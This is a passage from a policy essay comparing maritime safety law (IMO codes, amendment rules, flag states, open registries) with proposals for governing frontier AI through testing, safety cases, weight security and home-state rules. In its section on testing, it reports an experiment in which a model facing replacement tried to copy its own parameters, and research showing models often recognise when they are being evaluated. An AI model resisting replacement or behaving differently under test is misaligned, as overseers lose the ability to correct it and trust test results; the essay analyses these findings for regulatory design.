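In November 2022, the plan was to have the voluntary code in 2025 and the binding code in force on 1 January 2028. The binding code is now due in 2032, a delay of four years, or one full cycle. The new schedule has no slack, because adoption on 1 July 2030 would leave only the required 18 months before the code takes effect. If governments adopt it a few months late and make no exception, it may have to wait until 2036.

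The voluntary code already contains useful provisions. According to da Luz's *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control*, every autonomous ship should have a human master who is responsible at all times, though the master may work from a control centre on land. The override for navigation should be simple, immediately available and independent of the system it overrides. Systems should keep their records for at least 30 days, in enough detail for investigators to reconstruct what the operators and the software did.

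These are goals in that a shipbuilder can choose how to meet them. They may also still apply when the software changes, since a requirement for an independent override, for example, does not depend on which program steers the ship.

Da Luz cautions that because the code is voluntary, it does not automatically become one of the "generally accepted" regulations that UNCLOS obliges flag states to follow. Its influence will depend on how governments use it when they approve and certify ships, though their practice could shape what regulators and the industry consider reasonable. Da Luz also wants the trial period to record lost connections, failed overrides and near misses, as well as voyages that ended safely.

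For frontier AI, a voluntary stage would let governments learn which requirements work before making them binding, but that stage could last too long. A six-year gap between the voluntary and binding versions matters less for autonomous ships, which are still few, than it would for AI models that millions of people already use.

### Tonnage and computing power

Drafters of an AI treaty might copy Article VIII but replace merchant tonnage with computing power, the closest measure of a country's importance in frontier AI. An amendment would then fail if countries with at least half of the world's AI computing power objected.

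Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, estimated that the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power in their dataset of large AI systems, and China about 15 per cent. On those figures, the calculation is short:

- The United States could block any amendment alone, with 25 percentage points to spare.
- China could not block one alone.
- China and every other country together, with 25 per cent, could not block one by computing power if the United States accepted it. They would need more than one-third of the parties.

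The dataset covers only a minority of the world's AI computing power, and the estimate dates from early 2025. But the American share would still reach half even if it were a third lower than estimated. The bigger uncertainty is which country a chip counts towards, since one that an American company owns in a Gulf data centre could count towards the American total or the host country's. Ships have a registered flag and a certified tonnage, but no treaty requires anyone to register AI chips or report where they are.

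No ship register has comparable power. Of the three largest, Liberia and Panama each have roughly a sixth of the world fleet's carrying capacity and the Marshall Islands has about an eighth, according to UN Trade and Development's *Review of Maritime Transport* (2024). SOLAS uses gross tonnage, a slightly different measure, but the pattern is similar. No single register could block an amendment, and even the three together would fall a little short of half.

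The tonnage rule works in shipping because it can stop an amendment that much of the world's fleet would reject, without giving any one state a veto. If the rule counted computing power instead of tonnage, it would give the United States a veto. The drafters could remove that formal veto by raising the threshold to 80 per cent, so that the United States would need at least one partner to block an amendment, or by requiring objections from several countries. But the United States could still object and stay outside the amendment, leaving it in force only for countries with about a quarter of the computing power. The veto therefore reflects where developers have built their data centres, and I would not call it simply a drafting mistake.

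### Eighteen months against a four-month doubling

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) used a stricter version that requires success 80 per cent of the time, and found a doubling time of just over four months.

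If the length doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of 2 to the power of the number of months divided by four:

| Wait | Months | Doublings | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest possible, from adoption to force | 18 | 4.5 | About 23 times |
| Shortest possible, including circulation | 24 | 6 | 64 times |
| Pilot rule, from adoption to force | 30 | 7.5 | About 180 times |

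Suppose governments adopt a testing rule when the best models can complete tasks that take a person one hour. By the earliest date the rule could bind anyone, the best models would be completing tasks that take a person about 23 hours, or nearly three working days.

The result depends heavily on the doubling time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives 89 days for the period since 2024, which would mean about 70-fold growth in 18 months. The average since 2019 is closer to six and a half months, which would mean about sevenfold growth. METR also warns that its current tasks cannot reliably measure lengths above 16 hours, so nobody can be sure that the recent pace has continued. Also, a model that completes tasks twice as long is not necessarily twice as dangerous.

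Even the slowest of these rates would be a problem for a rule that names a particular test. If governments had written METR's tasks into a treaty amendment in early 2025, the amendment would have entered into force in the second half of 2026 at the earliest, after the best models had reached the limit of what those tasks could measure. A duty to test for dangerous capabilities before release, using current methods, would have stayed useful much longer.

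### A faster body for the technical details

Supporters of a treaty can reply that it only needs to set the goals, while a technical body updates the tests and thresholds. The EU similarly puts its deadlines for incident reports in the code of practice, not in the AI Act. Shipping has a precedent in the classification societies' structural rules.

This answers much of the objection about speed. If task length doubles every four months and a technical body could change a required test in three months, task length would grow by about two-thirds in that time, compared with 23-fold under the SOLAS minimum. Governments could keep the slower procedure for changes to the goals or the body's powers.

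States would have to hand over a good deal of control, though. The goal of the pilot ladder rule leaves fairly little open in the details, since most people can agree on what it means to climb aboard safely. A goal such as "keep the risk of catastrophe acceptably low" leaves far more open. Whoever chooses the tests and the passing score for an AI model decides much of what the standard requires, including perhaps whether a company can release its product. IMO members kept Article VIII's procedure even for the details of a ladder, so the United States and China seem unlikely to readily let a technical body set the details for frontier models on its own.

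As a compromise, the body's changes could take effect after a short objection period in which governments could object only to matters the body had no authority to decide. Governments would keep some protection against overreach but could not hold up every new test. National laws would also have to refer to the current version of the technical rules. If a country copied a fixed version into its statute, its legislature would have to vote again each time a test changed.

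## What a common safety standard for frontier AI could require

Governments need to agree on an initial AI standard before a technical body can keep it up to date. Agreement was fairly simple for lifeboats, because a surveyor can compare the number of places in the boats with the number of people the ship may carry, and a second surveyor should get the same answer.

Nobody has an equivalent count for the safety of an AI model. Dean Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI strategy, complained about this in June 2026, when officials were restricting the newest American models. He wrote in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to win approval for a broad release.

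### Why a clean test does not prove a model safe

Suppose a tester asks a model for dangerous help 1,000 times, in different words, and the model refuses every time. If the model's true failure rate is p, the chance of n refusals in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance is 5 per cent when p is roughly 3/n. After 1,000 refusals, the tester can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the model fails less than about 0.3 per cent of the time.

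A service that receives a million such requests could still give dangerous help up to 3,000 times. The tester would need about three million attempts without a failure to bring the limit down to one in a million. Even that assumes the attempts are a fair sample of users' requests, but people who want dangerous help will not ask at random.

A standard can be much more precise about what the developer has to do. For example, a requirement to test the model before release and give the regulator the full results is nearly as easy to check as the number of lifeboats on a ship, though how much it improves safety depends on the tests.

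### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of ability that triggers extra duties. For example, a developer might need stronger safeguards once its model could help someone without scientific training make a biological weapon. To show whether the model has reached that threshold, the developer could provide test scores and the results of trials in which people attempt a harmless version of the task with and without the model. A government institute could repeat the tests and trials if it had access to the model.

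Developers currently choose their own thresholds, as the American state laws allow. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, would have federal agencies publish common hazard levels within six months, each with its own required safeguards. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The idea comes from nuclear sites and laboratory biosafety levels.

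Biosafety levels are easier to apply than capability thresholds for AI, because a laboratory usually knows which pathogen it has. A developer has to infer what its model can do from test results, which can be unstable. In June 2026, METR produced three incompatible time-horizon estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and warned that they were not robust. If a law had set its threshold between the highest and lowest estimates, regulators could not have used them to determine whether the model was covered.

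The software around a model also affects its score. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports two results from the same day for OpenAI's flagship model on a set of puzzle-like games. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with a standard set-up and 99.9 per cent with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context, the material it works from. Astra would therefore exceed a threshold of 80 per cent only if it were tested with the second set-up.

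Benchmarks also stop distinguishing between the strongest models once scores approach the maximum. When Epoch AI, a research organisation, launched the hardest tier of its FrontierMath benchmark in July 2025, the best model scored about 5 per cent. By September 2026 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected set of problems, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The corrections were needed because Epoch had found errors that affected 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. In a binding test, errors on that scale would give developers good grounds to challenge the regulator's decisions.

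Training compute, which several laws already use, avoids most of these problems because it does not depend on a test. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty with a compute threshold above which developers would face rigorous oversight. But a developer with a more efficient training method could build a model below the threshold that is as capable as one above it.

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues for regulating the company rather than the model, because thresholds tied to a model's features quickly go out of date. A company's total spending on AI research, for example, appears in its accounts and does not depend on any benchmark. A spending threshold would still not cover a dangerous model from a small company.

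### Testing before release and internal deployment

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed five principles for AI legislation at the end of November 2026. Hot Air's hostile commentary *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) lists them, including a risk assessment before a developer trains a new frontier model or uses it internally. Government agencies or organisations they license would also test models, and the government could block training, internal deployment or release if the risk was unacceptable.

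The developer's evidence would be a record of its tests, showing which model version it tested, with what tools, how many attempts it allowed and what happened in each. The failures matter most, and a summary can easily leave them out.

A market state can test a released model by buying access to it, but it cannot buy access to a model that only the developer's staff use. Testing before internal deployment therefore requires the developer to grant access or the home state to compel it. Some developers have begun to give independent evaluators the same access as staff, according to Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies*.

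A model may behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. Given one of each, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as more likely to be a test 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people and 50 per cent for guessing. The experiment did not show that models behaved better when they recognised a test, but good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence if the model may have known it was being tested.

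Tests can also make a model look worse than it would be in ordinary use. il Giornale's *Il freno d'emergenza dell'Ia* describes a December 2024 experiment in which Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation, told an OpenAI model to succeed at any cost and let it discover that it was about to be replaced. The model tried to copy what it took to be its own parameters. The newspaper treats this as a warning from the laboratory, since the researchers had built the scenario to provoke this behaviour. A regulator could reasonably ask for more safeguards after such a result, but could not infer from it how often the model would do the same when working for a customer.

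The timing of the rules also matters. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out that holding a model back from the public for testing does not slow the growth of capabilities, because the developer keeps building. A rule that applied only at release could therefore leave a developer's most capable model untested.

In the United States, a power to block a model's release also faces a constitutional problem. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) argues that restricting the release of open models, or access to models over the internet, would be a prior restraint, meaning a ban on speech before it happens. American courts rarely allow prior restraints. A treaty would not solve the problem, because it cannot override the Constitution.

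### Written safety cases

A safety case is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. British law has required one for offshore oil installations since the 1990s, after the fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The operator has to explain why its own installation is safe, which suits industries where no two designs are alike.

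*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sets out several arguments that an AI developer could use to show that its model is safe. The simplest is that the model is not capable of causing a catastrophe. Once a model is capable, the developer can argue that its controls would prevent a catastrophe, or that the model would not attempt to cause one. These two arguments are much harder to support with tests, particularly if the model may recognise that it is being tested.

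A reviewer should look for the weakest step in the case and try to break it, which takes expertise and access to confidential material. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Dreksler, Homewood and colleagues (2026) envisage outside auditors doing this kind of work. The case should also name someone who can stop the model, and *il Giornale* adds that the stopping procedure should already have been tested in practice.

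A safety case can mislead if it is built on the assumption that the system is safe. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the dangers that led to the fire, largely because the people who prepared it assumed the aircraft was safe given its long record. An AI developer might be tempted to make the same assumption about a model that resembles its last one, especially as a release date approaches.

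### Protection of model weights

Rules on protecting model weights most closely resemble ship safety rules. A developer can show who is able to copy the weights, how it controls the computers that hold them, and what happened when hired specialists tried to break in. Security firms and government agencies already do similar checks for banks and defence contractors. Amodei's plan includes simulated attacks to test how well a developer protects its weights and algorithmic secrets.

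*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report from the research institute RAND, defines five security levels by the attacker a developer could withstand, from an amateur to the most capable states. A treaty could use such a scale and require a higher level as a model's capabilities grow.

A failed break-in shows only that those testers could not get in with the time and methods they had. A foreign intelligence service may have more of both, and a developer that has detected no theft may have missed one. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks it entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing weights from American companies. He suggests that Congress could require developers to fix this before they train more powerful models. He offers no proof of theft, but the rule would make sense even if none had happened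 yet, because a developer cannot take back stolen weights.

The security requirement makes no sense for open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights deliberately. A common standard would have to exempt these models or restrict their publication, and restricting publication again raises the question of prior restraint. Good security also does not stop a model from misbehaving on the developer's own computers.

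### Limits on automated AI research

Recursive self-improvement is AI speeding up the development of AI. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for a federal law, reports early signs of it in current systems. If it accelerates, governments will find it even harder to keep a standard up to date.

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes that developers file confidential reports with the federal government every three months. The reports would include figures that an auditor could check and describe how people oversee automated work. Developers would also report any material change within four business days.

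In September 2026, Amodei suggested that the United States and China agree on a "speed limit" for AI self-improvement, modeled on the SALT agreements that capped American and Soviet nuclear missiles. Missiles can be counted, but there is no accepted unit for how fast an AI system improves its successor.

A developer could report how much computing power its AI agents use for research, how many experiments they start without human approval, and what share of their work a person reviews. An evaluator working inside the company could compare those reports with its records. Accurate figures can still mislead. A company whose engineers approve every change would report 100 per cent human review, even if each engineer approved 500 changes a day and could barely check them.

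Other proposals limit the inputs to research, which are easier to measure. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would cap the number of operations used in training, verify the cap by tracking AI chips, and restrict dangerous research. Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* describes a plan from October 2026 to build the limit into hardware. For about ten years, manufacturers would stop making chips suitable for training frontier models and instead make chips that can only run existing models.

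An inspector can count chips much more easily than judge research. But a rule based on chips would be blunter, stopping harmless training along with the dangerous kind, and companies would still own the training chips they had already bought. Restrictions on research also face legal trouble in the United States. Mark and Scher think a system for classifying AI research as secret would be a classic prior restraint.

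### Who is writing the technical standards

SC 42, a joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), does most of the formal work on AI standards. ISO and IEC are private bodies whose members are national delegations with equal votes. Their standards are voluntary unless a law refers to them.

*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (Fort, 2024) finds that the ISO/IEC committee on AI had worked mostly on terminology and general AI, and less on the tests that frontier safety needs. ISO and IEC standards usually come up for revision every five years, though a committee can start earlier. Most are behind a paywall. The committee's best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), covers how an organisation manages its AI work. Auditors can certify a company against it, but the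 certificate concerns the company's procedures and is not evidence that a particular model is safe.

The European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing standards to support the EU AI Act. The European Commission wanted the first set by April 2025, but the bodies missed that deadline. Those standards concern "high-risk" uses such as hiring, so they would not have settled how to test a frontier model. In July 2026 the EU postponed the Act's duties for those uses until December 2027 at the earliest. Developers of frontier models rely on the code of practice until a European standard for those models exists.

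Government AI safety institutes have more relevant expertise, since some of them test frontier models themselves. They formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in 2024, which became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025. The network cannot impose requirements on developers, but its members have run joint tests. A 2025 exercise on AI agents covered data leaks, fraud and cybersecurity, and was mainly about testing methods.

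Fort compares three groups of countries that could write standards with the institutes' help:

| Group | Speed of response | Legitimacy | Expertise | A standard that would suit it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten mostly wealthy countries and the EU, which signed the 2024 Seoul Declaration on AI | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| The United States and China, perhaps with the other Seoul signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
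| A broad range of countries, as in SC 42 | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) |

On this view, the group best placed to write safety thresholds does not include China, so one of the two countries that matter most would not have agreed to them at the start. An incident-response standard would be more modest, but both countries might accept it.

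### Binding the process before the tests are good

Law professors Craig Martin and Michael J. Kelly published a two-part series on AI governance in November 2026. Just Security's *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* argues that mutual restraint is the rational choice for the United States and China. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* argues that governments can constrain how companies develop and deploy frontier AI in ways that allow verification, reporting and independent audit.

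Their claim is plausible because it concerns the process. An auditor can verify that a developer ran its tests before deployment, kept the results and restricted access to the weights, but would struggle to verify that a model will never help with a weapon. Limits on automated research fall in between, because a company can report its figures long before anyone agrees what the limits should be.

The Titanic's lifeboats complied with a rule that was easy to verify but outdated. A binding AI test could also go out of date, or developers could train models to pass it without reducing the risk it was meant to measure. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, describes its own numerical thresholds as guesses. It suggests leaving such details out of the final treaty, much as the nuclear non-proliferation treaty left inspection arrangements to separate agreements with the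 International Atomic Energy Agency.

Ball also objects, in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, that the risks of frontier AI are too varied for one licensing body, and that such a body would attract political pressure from the industry and its opponents. He would have private organisations verify developers' safety claims instead. He does not think governments should leave AI alone, and his argument is stronger against a single official who approves models than against a duty to produce evidence.

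*Radical Optionality*, an essay by Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the research institute LawAI, argues that governments should start by gathering and sharing information. Governments could regulate too early and lose the benefits of AI, or too late and face a disaster. Winter and Bullock recommend measures that prepare governments for either, including reporting requirements, whistleblower protection and secure channels between governments. These would also help fix the measurement problem, since regulators cannot write good tests without seeing the results of current ones.

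Process duties can be badly designed too. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a provision-by-provision reading of OpenAI's proposal for the Institute for Security and Technology, finds that the proposal's main duties depend on unstated prerequisites. A duty to "manage serious risks", for example, cannot work until someone decides which risks are serious. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) warn in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* that quick fixes pile up and make later reform harder. They want Congress to create an expert agency with its own rules on testing and transparency.

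On balance, the case for binding process duties now is stronger, mainly because mistakes in them do less harm than mistakes in pass marks. An unnecessary report wastes some staff time, while a bad pass mark can keep a harmless model off the market or, worse, give official approval to a dangerous one. The objection about premature rules is a good reason to keep particular tests and scores out of the treaty, but it only weakly supports letting developers skip testing altogether.

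A first binding standard could be short. Before releasing a frontier model or using it extensively internally, the developer would test it for an agreed list of dangers using current methods and give the full results to a public authority. It would explain in writing why it considers the remaining risk acceptable, protect the weights to a level that matches the model's capabilities, and report regularly on how far AI is automating its research. The authority could order a delay where national law allows one. Governments would still have to decide what risk is acceptable and which state's authority the developer answers to.

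## The flag state, and which state would answer for an AI developer

The state that registers a ship is responsible for it, whoever owns it and wherever it sails. IMO's *Registration of ships and fraudulent registration matters* explains that because the high seas are open to everyone, some state has to take responsibility for each ship that uses them. UNCLOS gives the flag state authority over the ship and duties towards everyone else, but it leaves other states with little recourse if the flag state neglects those duties. A treaty on frontier AI could avoid that mistake. It would also have the advantage that a developer's main operations are much harder to move than a ship's registration.

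### What a flag gives a state

Article 91 of UNCLOS covers registration and the "genuine link" between ship and state. Article 92 limits each ship to one flag and gives the flag state exclusive jurisdiction over it on the high seas, with narrow exceptions. For example, a foreign warship may board a merchant ship that it reasonably suspects of piracy or slave trading, or of having no nationality. Article 94 requires the flag state to control its ships in "administrative, technical and social matters", which include the ship's papers, the state of its hull and the crew's working conditions.

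Suppose the tanker from the opening example, which flies State B's flag, is on the high seas when officials in State C learn that its hull is badly corroded. They cannot board it to check, but under Article 94 they can report the problem to State B, which must investigate and act if appropriate. If State B has no surveyors and ignores the report, State C can do very little until the tanker approaches its coast or enters one of its ports.

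### The genuine link

UNCLOS does not define the genuine link. Maritime nations used to require that a ship's owner or crew be their own nationals, but Barnes (2015), in *Flag States*, finds that this practice never became a rule of international law. In the 1950s, the drafters of an earlier treaty proposed letting other states refuse to recognise a ship's nationality if the link was missing. Governments kept the link requirement in the final text but removed this penalty, because it limited their sovereignty and developing countries opposed it.

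In 1986 governments adopted a convention on ship registration that dealt with ownership, crewing and management. It needs 40 states with more than 25 per cent of the world's tonnage to take effect, and by March 2020 only 15 had joined. Barnes thinks it would not have constrained states much even if it had taken effect, because its conditions were open-ended.

The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea narrowed the genuine link requirement further in 1999, in a case about the *Saiga*, a tanker that Guinea had arrested. Guinea argued that it did not have to recognise the ship's registration in Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, because the ship had no genuine link to that country. The tribunal held that the requirement exists to make flag states carry out their duties, and that other states cannot challenge a registration because the link is missing. It took the same view in the *Virginia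 G* case in 2014.

Barnes considers this logical, since a state that really controls a ship can hardly lack a link to it. But it means nobody tests the link before registration. A state could put 200 tankers on its register before hiring its first surveyor, and other states could only complain about the results.

### Open registries and their safety records

An open registry accepts ships whose owners live elsewhere. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands had the largest registers at the start of 2026, while the largest owners were in Greece, China and Japan, according to *Maritime and other transport* (2026), a data page from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body. Voronoi's *The Maritime Giants* reports that in January 2025 Liberia had 17.4 per cent of the world fleet's carrying capacity, Panama 15.2 per cent and the Marshall Islands 12.5 per cent, or 45.1 per cent together. *Over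 55% of the global merchant fleet sails under an open flag*, from the German shipping institute ISL, puts Liberia slightly higher, at 18.1 per cent and about 5,400 ships, while only 789 ships fly the Greek flag.

Open registries weakened the system by letting owners choose their regulator, which allows states to undercut one another. It can also become hard to tell who is responsible for a ship. The Prestige broke in two off Spain in 2002 with some 77,000 tons of oil on board. It had a Liberian corporate owner, a Greek operator, Bahamian registration and an American classification society, according to Allen's *Revisiting the Thames Formula* (2009).

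Allen sees reliance on flag states as the weak link in maritime law, because some are unable to control their ships and others are unwilling. Money and training can help the first group but will do little to change the second.

The large open registries have better records than this history suggests. The International Chamber of Shipping, a shipowners' association, rates flag states on 19 criteria, including the results of port inspections and the treaties they have ratified. MarineLink's *ICS Publishes 2025-2026 Flag State Performance Table* (2026) reports that the five largest open registries (the Bahamas, Liberia, the Marshall Islands, Malta and Panama) each had at most one negative indicator. These five include the flag states of the Prestige and of the Erika, a Maltese-registered tanker that broke up off France in 1999. Shipowners have an interest in defending open registries because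 they benefit from them, but they do not control the port inspections on which much of the table is based.

Registering foreign-owned ships does not by itmake a flag state careless. A small country can employ surveyors around the world and strike bad ships off its register. A large registry has good reason to do both, because its customers need to trade at ports with strict inspectors. The IMO no longer tries to discourage open registries. It now presses every flag state to carry out its duties under Article 94, including through audits.

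### The shadow fleet and false flags

The worst ships have often moved to smaller registries. In 2023 the Pablo, a tanker under Gabon's flag, caught fire off Malaysia, and rescuers could not account for three of its crew. In July 2024 a supertanker under the flag of São Tomé and Príncipe collided with another tanker near Singapore and left the scene with its tracking system off. The Global Maritime Forum, a non-profit, cites both as examples of ships that exploit gaps in maritime governance.

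Such ships belong to the shadow fleet, which carries oil in breach of sanctions on Russia, Iran and Venezuela. The Forum cites the US Congressional Research Service, which estimated that more than 1,600 of about 7,500 tankers worldwide, or about one in five, had carried oil under sanctions. Carrying sanctioned oil does not prove that a tanker is unsafe. The Forum also reports that about 70 per cent of the fleet is more than 15 years old and that many of the tankers lack proper insurance, which is more worrying for safety.

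Other ships claim a flag they have no right to fly. The IMO's Legal Committee heard in April 2026 that 529 ships had done this in the past year, according to MarineLink's *IMO Approves New Guidelines on Ship Registration*. Criminal groups had used the flags of nearly 40 member states without those states' knowledge or consent. For comparison, 529 is about a tenth of the number of ships on Liberia's register.

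Some of these ships keep flying a flag after their registration has ended. Others broadcast another ship's identity, and some fraudsters set up a convincing website for a registry that the supposed flag state knows nothing about. A ship with a false flag has no nationality, so any state may exercise jurisdiction over it, but officials first have to discover the fraud. The committee approved guidelines on checking the identities of ships and their owners, but registries can ignore them because no binding treaty governs how states register ships.

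### Four tests for a developer's home state

An AI treaty would need an equivalent of ship registration. It should assign each developer to one state, so that none is left without a responsible regulator, and that state should be able to find out what the developer is doing and stop it. In the opening example, the company incorporates in State A, trains its model in State B and sells access to users in State C. Suppose also that its executives and most of its engineers work in State A, and it serves its customers from computers in State C.

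Incorporation is the closest match to a flag. Every company has a place of incorporation that anyone can look up. The courts of that state can fine the company, order it to hand over documents or, as a last resort, dissolve it. But if the company had only a lawyer's address there, inspectors would find nobody to question and no machines to switch off. The company could also create a subsidiary in another state to own the model, so the test would have to use the place of incorporation of the parent company that controls the group.

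A **headquarters** test also selects State A, and makes enforcement much easier. State A's officials can interview the people who decide whether to train and release a model, search their offices, and prosecute executives who lie. They can also stop work in State B by giving orders to the managers who direct it. But locating a company's headquarters takes some judgement, since a company can divide its executives between two countries. Tax authorities already face this problem when they work out where a company's management really is.

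**Place of training** leads to State B, whose officials can enter the data centre and cut off its power. Suppose the model needs 2 × 10²⁶ operations and the company uses 100,000 chips, each averaging 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Training takes:

2 × 10²⁶ ÷ (100,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 5,000,000 seconds, or about 58 days

State B therefore has nearly two months in which to act. After that, it can quickly lose control of the model, because the developer can send the weights abroad. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which a connection of 10 gigabits a second can transfer in about 27 minutes. State B may also not know what to look for, because data centre owners often rent machines to customers without seeing what they compute.

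**Location of the servers** would make State C responsible, and State C can shut the service down on its territory. That could be very useful in an emergency, but the company can run the same weights on servers in another country. A popular model also runs in many countries at once, so this test would give its developer several home states.

The state where a developer has its headquarters has the most control over it, so a treaty could make that state responsible and use the place of incorporation to settle cases where the headquarters is in dispute. Under that rule, the company in the example would answer to State A, but it would answer to State B if everyone worked there and State A had only the lawyer's address. A state that hosts training would still need its own duty, such as refusing to allow a very large training run until the home state confirms that it is supervising the developer.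 A public list of developers and their home states would make false claims of supervision easy to catch.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would instead have every party prevent the development of artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) "within their borders and jurisdictions". States A, B and C would all have to act, so nobody would need to choose between them.

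That works well for a ban, because any of the three can enforce it alone. It works less well for a duty to test models, because a regulator has to read the evidence and make a decision, and each might leave that to the other two. The way AI companies already divide their work encourages this. Society for Computers and Law's *The Drawbacks of International Law in Governing Artificial Intelligence* cites the scholar Chinmayi Arun, who describes companies that have data labelled in one country, test their algorithms in another and sell the product in many more.

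The treaty would also need to let other parties stop recognising State A's approvals if State A accepted the role of home state but never examined the developer. Governments removed the equivalent remedy from the law of the sea in 1958. Without it, State A could become a flag of convenience for AI even under a well-drafted headquarters test.

### How easily a developer could move

A developer could change its place of incorporation by winning a shareholders' vote and paying the resulting tax, and it could move its servers even more easily, which is another reason not to base the treaty on either. Moving a headquarters or a large training operation would take far longer.

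Data centres are the most obvious obstacle to relocating. A developer cannot move the building, its cooling system or its connection to the power grid, and another country may need years to provide a replacement. The developer could rent capacity abroad, but only where enough advanced chips are already installed. The United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in a dataset of large AI systems from early 2025, so a developer that left the country would have few alternatives.

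New data-centre capacity moves more easily than existing capacity because its owner has to choose a site anyway. *Extraterritorial Environmental Accountability of AI Data Centers*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, examined where companies put data centres abroad. For every extra 100 grams of carbon dioxide that a host's grid emitted per kilowatt-hour, the host's chance of attracting new capacity rose by 8.1 percentage points. The builders may have been following cheap or plentiful power, so the result is weak evidence that they seek out lax environmental rules, and it does not concern AI safety rules. But it suggests that companies are willing to build abroad when conditions suit them.

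Staff can relocate much more easily as individuals than as a group. A few hundred researchers may hold most of a developer's practical knowledge, and they have families, visas and offers from competitors who are staying. A developer that announced a move to escape safety rules could lose some of the people it most needed to bring.

Export controls add a barrier that shipowners do not face. American companies design most of the leading AI chips, so the US government can refuse the licences that a rival host would need to import them. It can also restrict the models, as it did with two of Anthropic's in June 2026. A developer moving out of the United States might have to leave its best weights behind. However, these controls depend on current policy, and the government could lift them for an ally with weaker safety rules.

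A developer is more likely to relocate gradually, opening its next data centre or research office abroad while its headquarters stays put. The headquarters test would still work fairly well, since the home state would still control the people in charge. Under the place-of-training test, a new state would become responsible each time the developer trained somewhere else, so that test would work badly.

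Business can also move to laxer states without any developer moving. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* points out that Chinese companies already produce models near the frontier. If the United States paused development and China did not, Chinese models would catch up with American ones and then overtake them. Costly safety rules could have a similar effect on a smaller scale if customers switched to a competitor that did not have to follow them. A home-state test cannot prevent this, so the states where the competitors are based would need common rules.

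Governments may also weaken their rules because a developer threatens to leave, even if it never would. Officials cannot easily tell whether the threat is real, and voters would notice the loss of a large employer more than a small increase in risk. The barriers to relocation give officials good reason to resist such threats.

### Few hosts

A shipowner whom Liberia turns away can try Gabon, or set up a false registry. A frontier AI developer has fewer options, because only a few countries could provide the chips, power and staff it needs. An AI treaty would therefore need to bring in far fewer governments than a shipping treaty does to keep developers from escaping its rules by moving. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* bases its whole proposal on a coalition led by the United States and China.

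But this gives those two countries a power that no flag state has. If Liberia rejected a new safety rule, more than four-fifths of the world's shipping capacity would still be under other flags, whereas if the United States rejected an AI standard, the home state of most of the leading developers would not apply it. The Indian Express opinion article *AI global governance needs China to sign on* describes China as the only other country with genuine frontier capability, and adds that a regime governing only Western developers would not cover China's open-weight models.

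After meeting China's president, Xi Jinping, in September 2026, President Trump said he would rather not integrate with China on AI "because we're leading by a lot", according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). A few days earlier, he had told the United Nations that Washington would oppose any "globalist scheme of control". China says it is open to oversight within the UN, but it did not sign a call by more than 20 leaders for international controls on frontier models.

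I think the concentration makes a common standard harder to establish but easier to maintain. As long as the United States refuses to adopt one, smaller states cannot replace it as the home state of American developers, however they draft the test. If both countries agreed, a developer that wanted to avoid the standard would have almost nowhere else to train a competitive model.

### A duty that applies without a new treaty

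General international law already prohibits states from knowingly letting others use their territory to harm other states. In 1946, mines in Albanian waters damaged two British warships in the Corfu Channel and killed 44 people. In 1949, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible, without finding that it had laid the mines, because it must have known about them and had not warned the ships.

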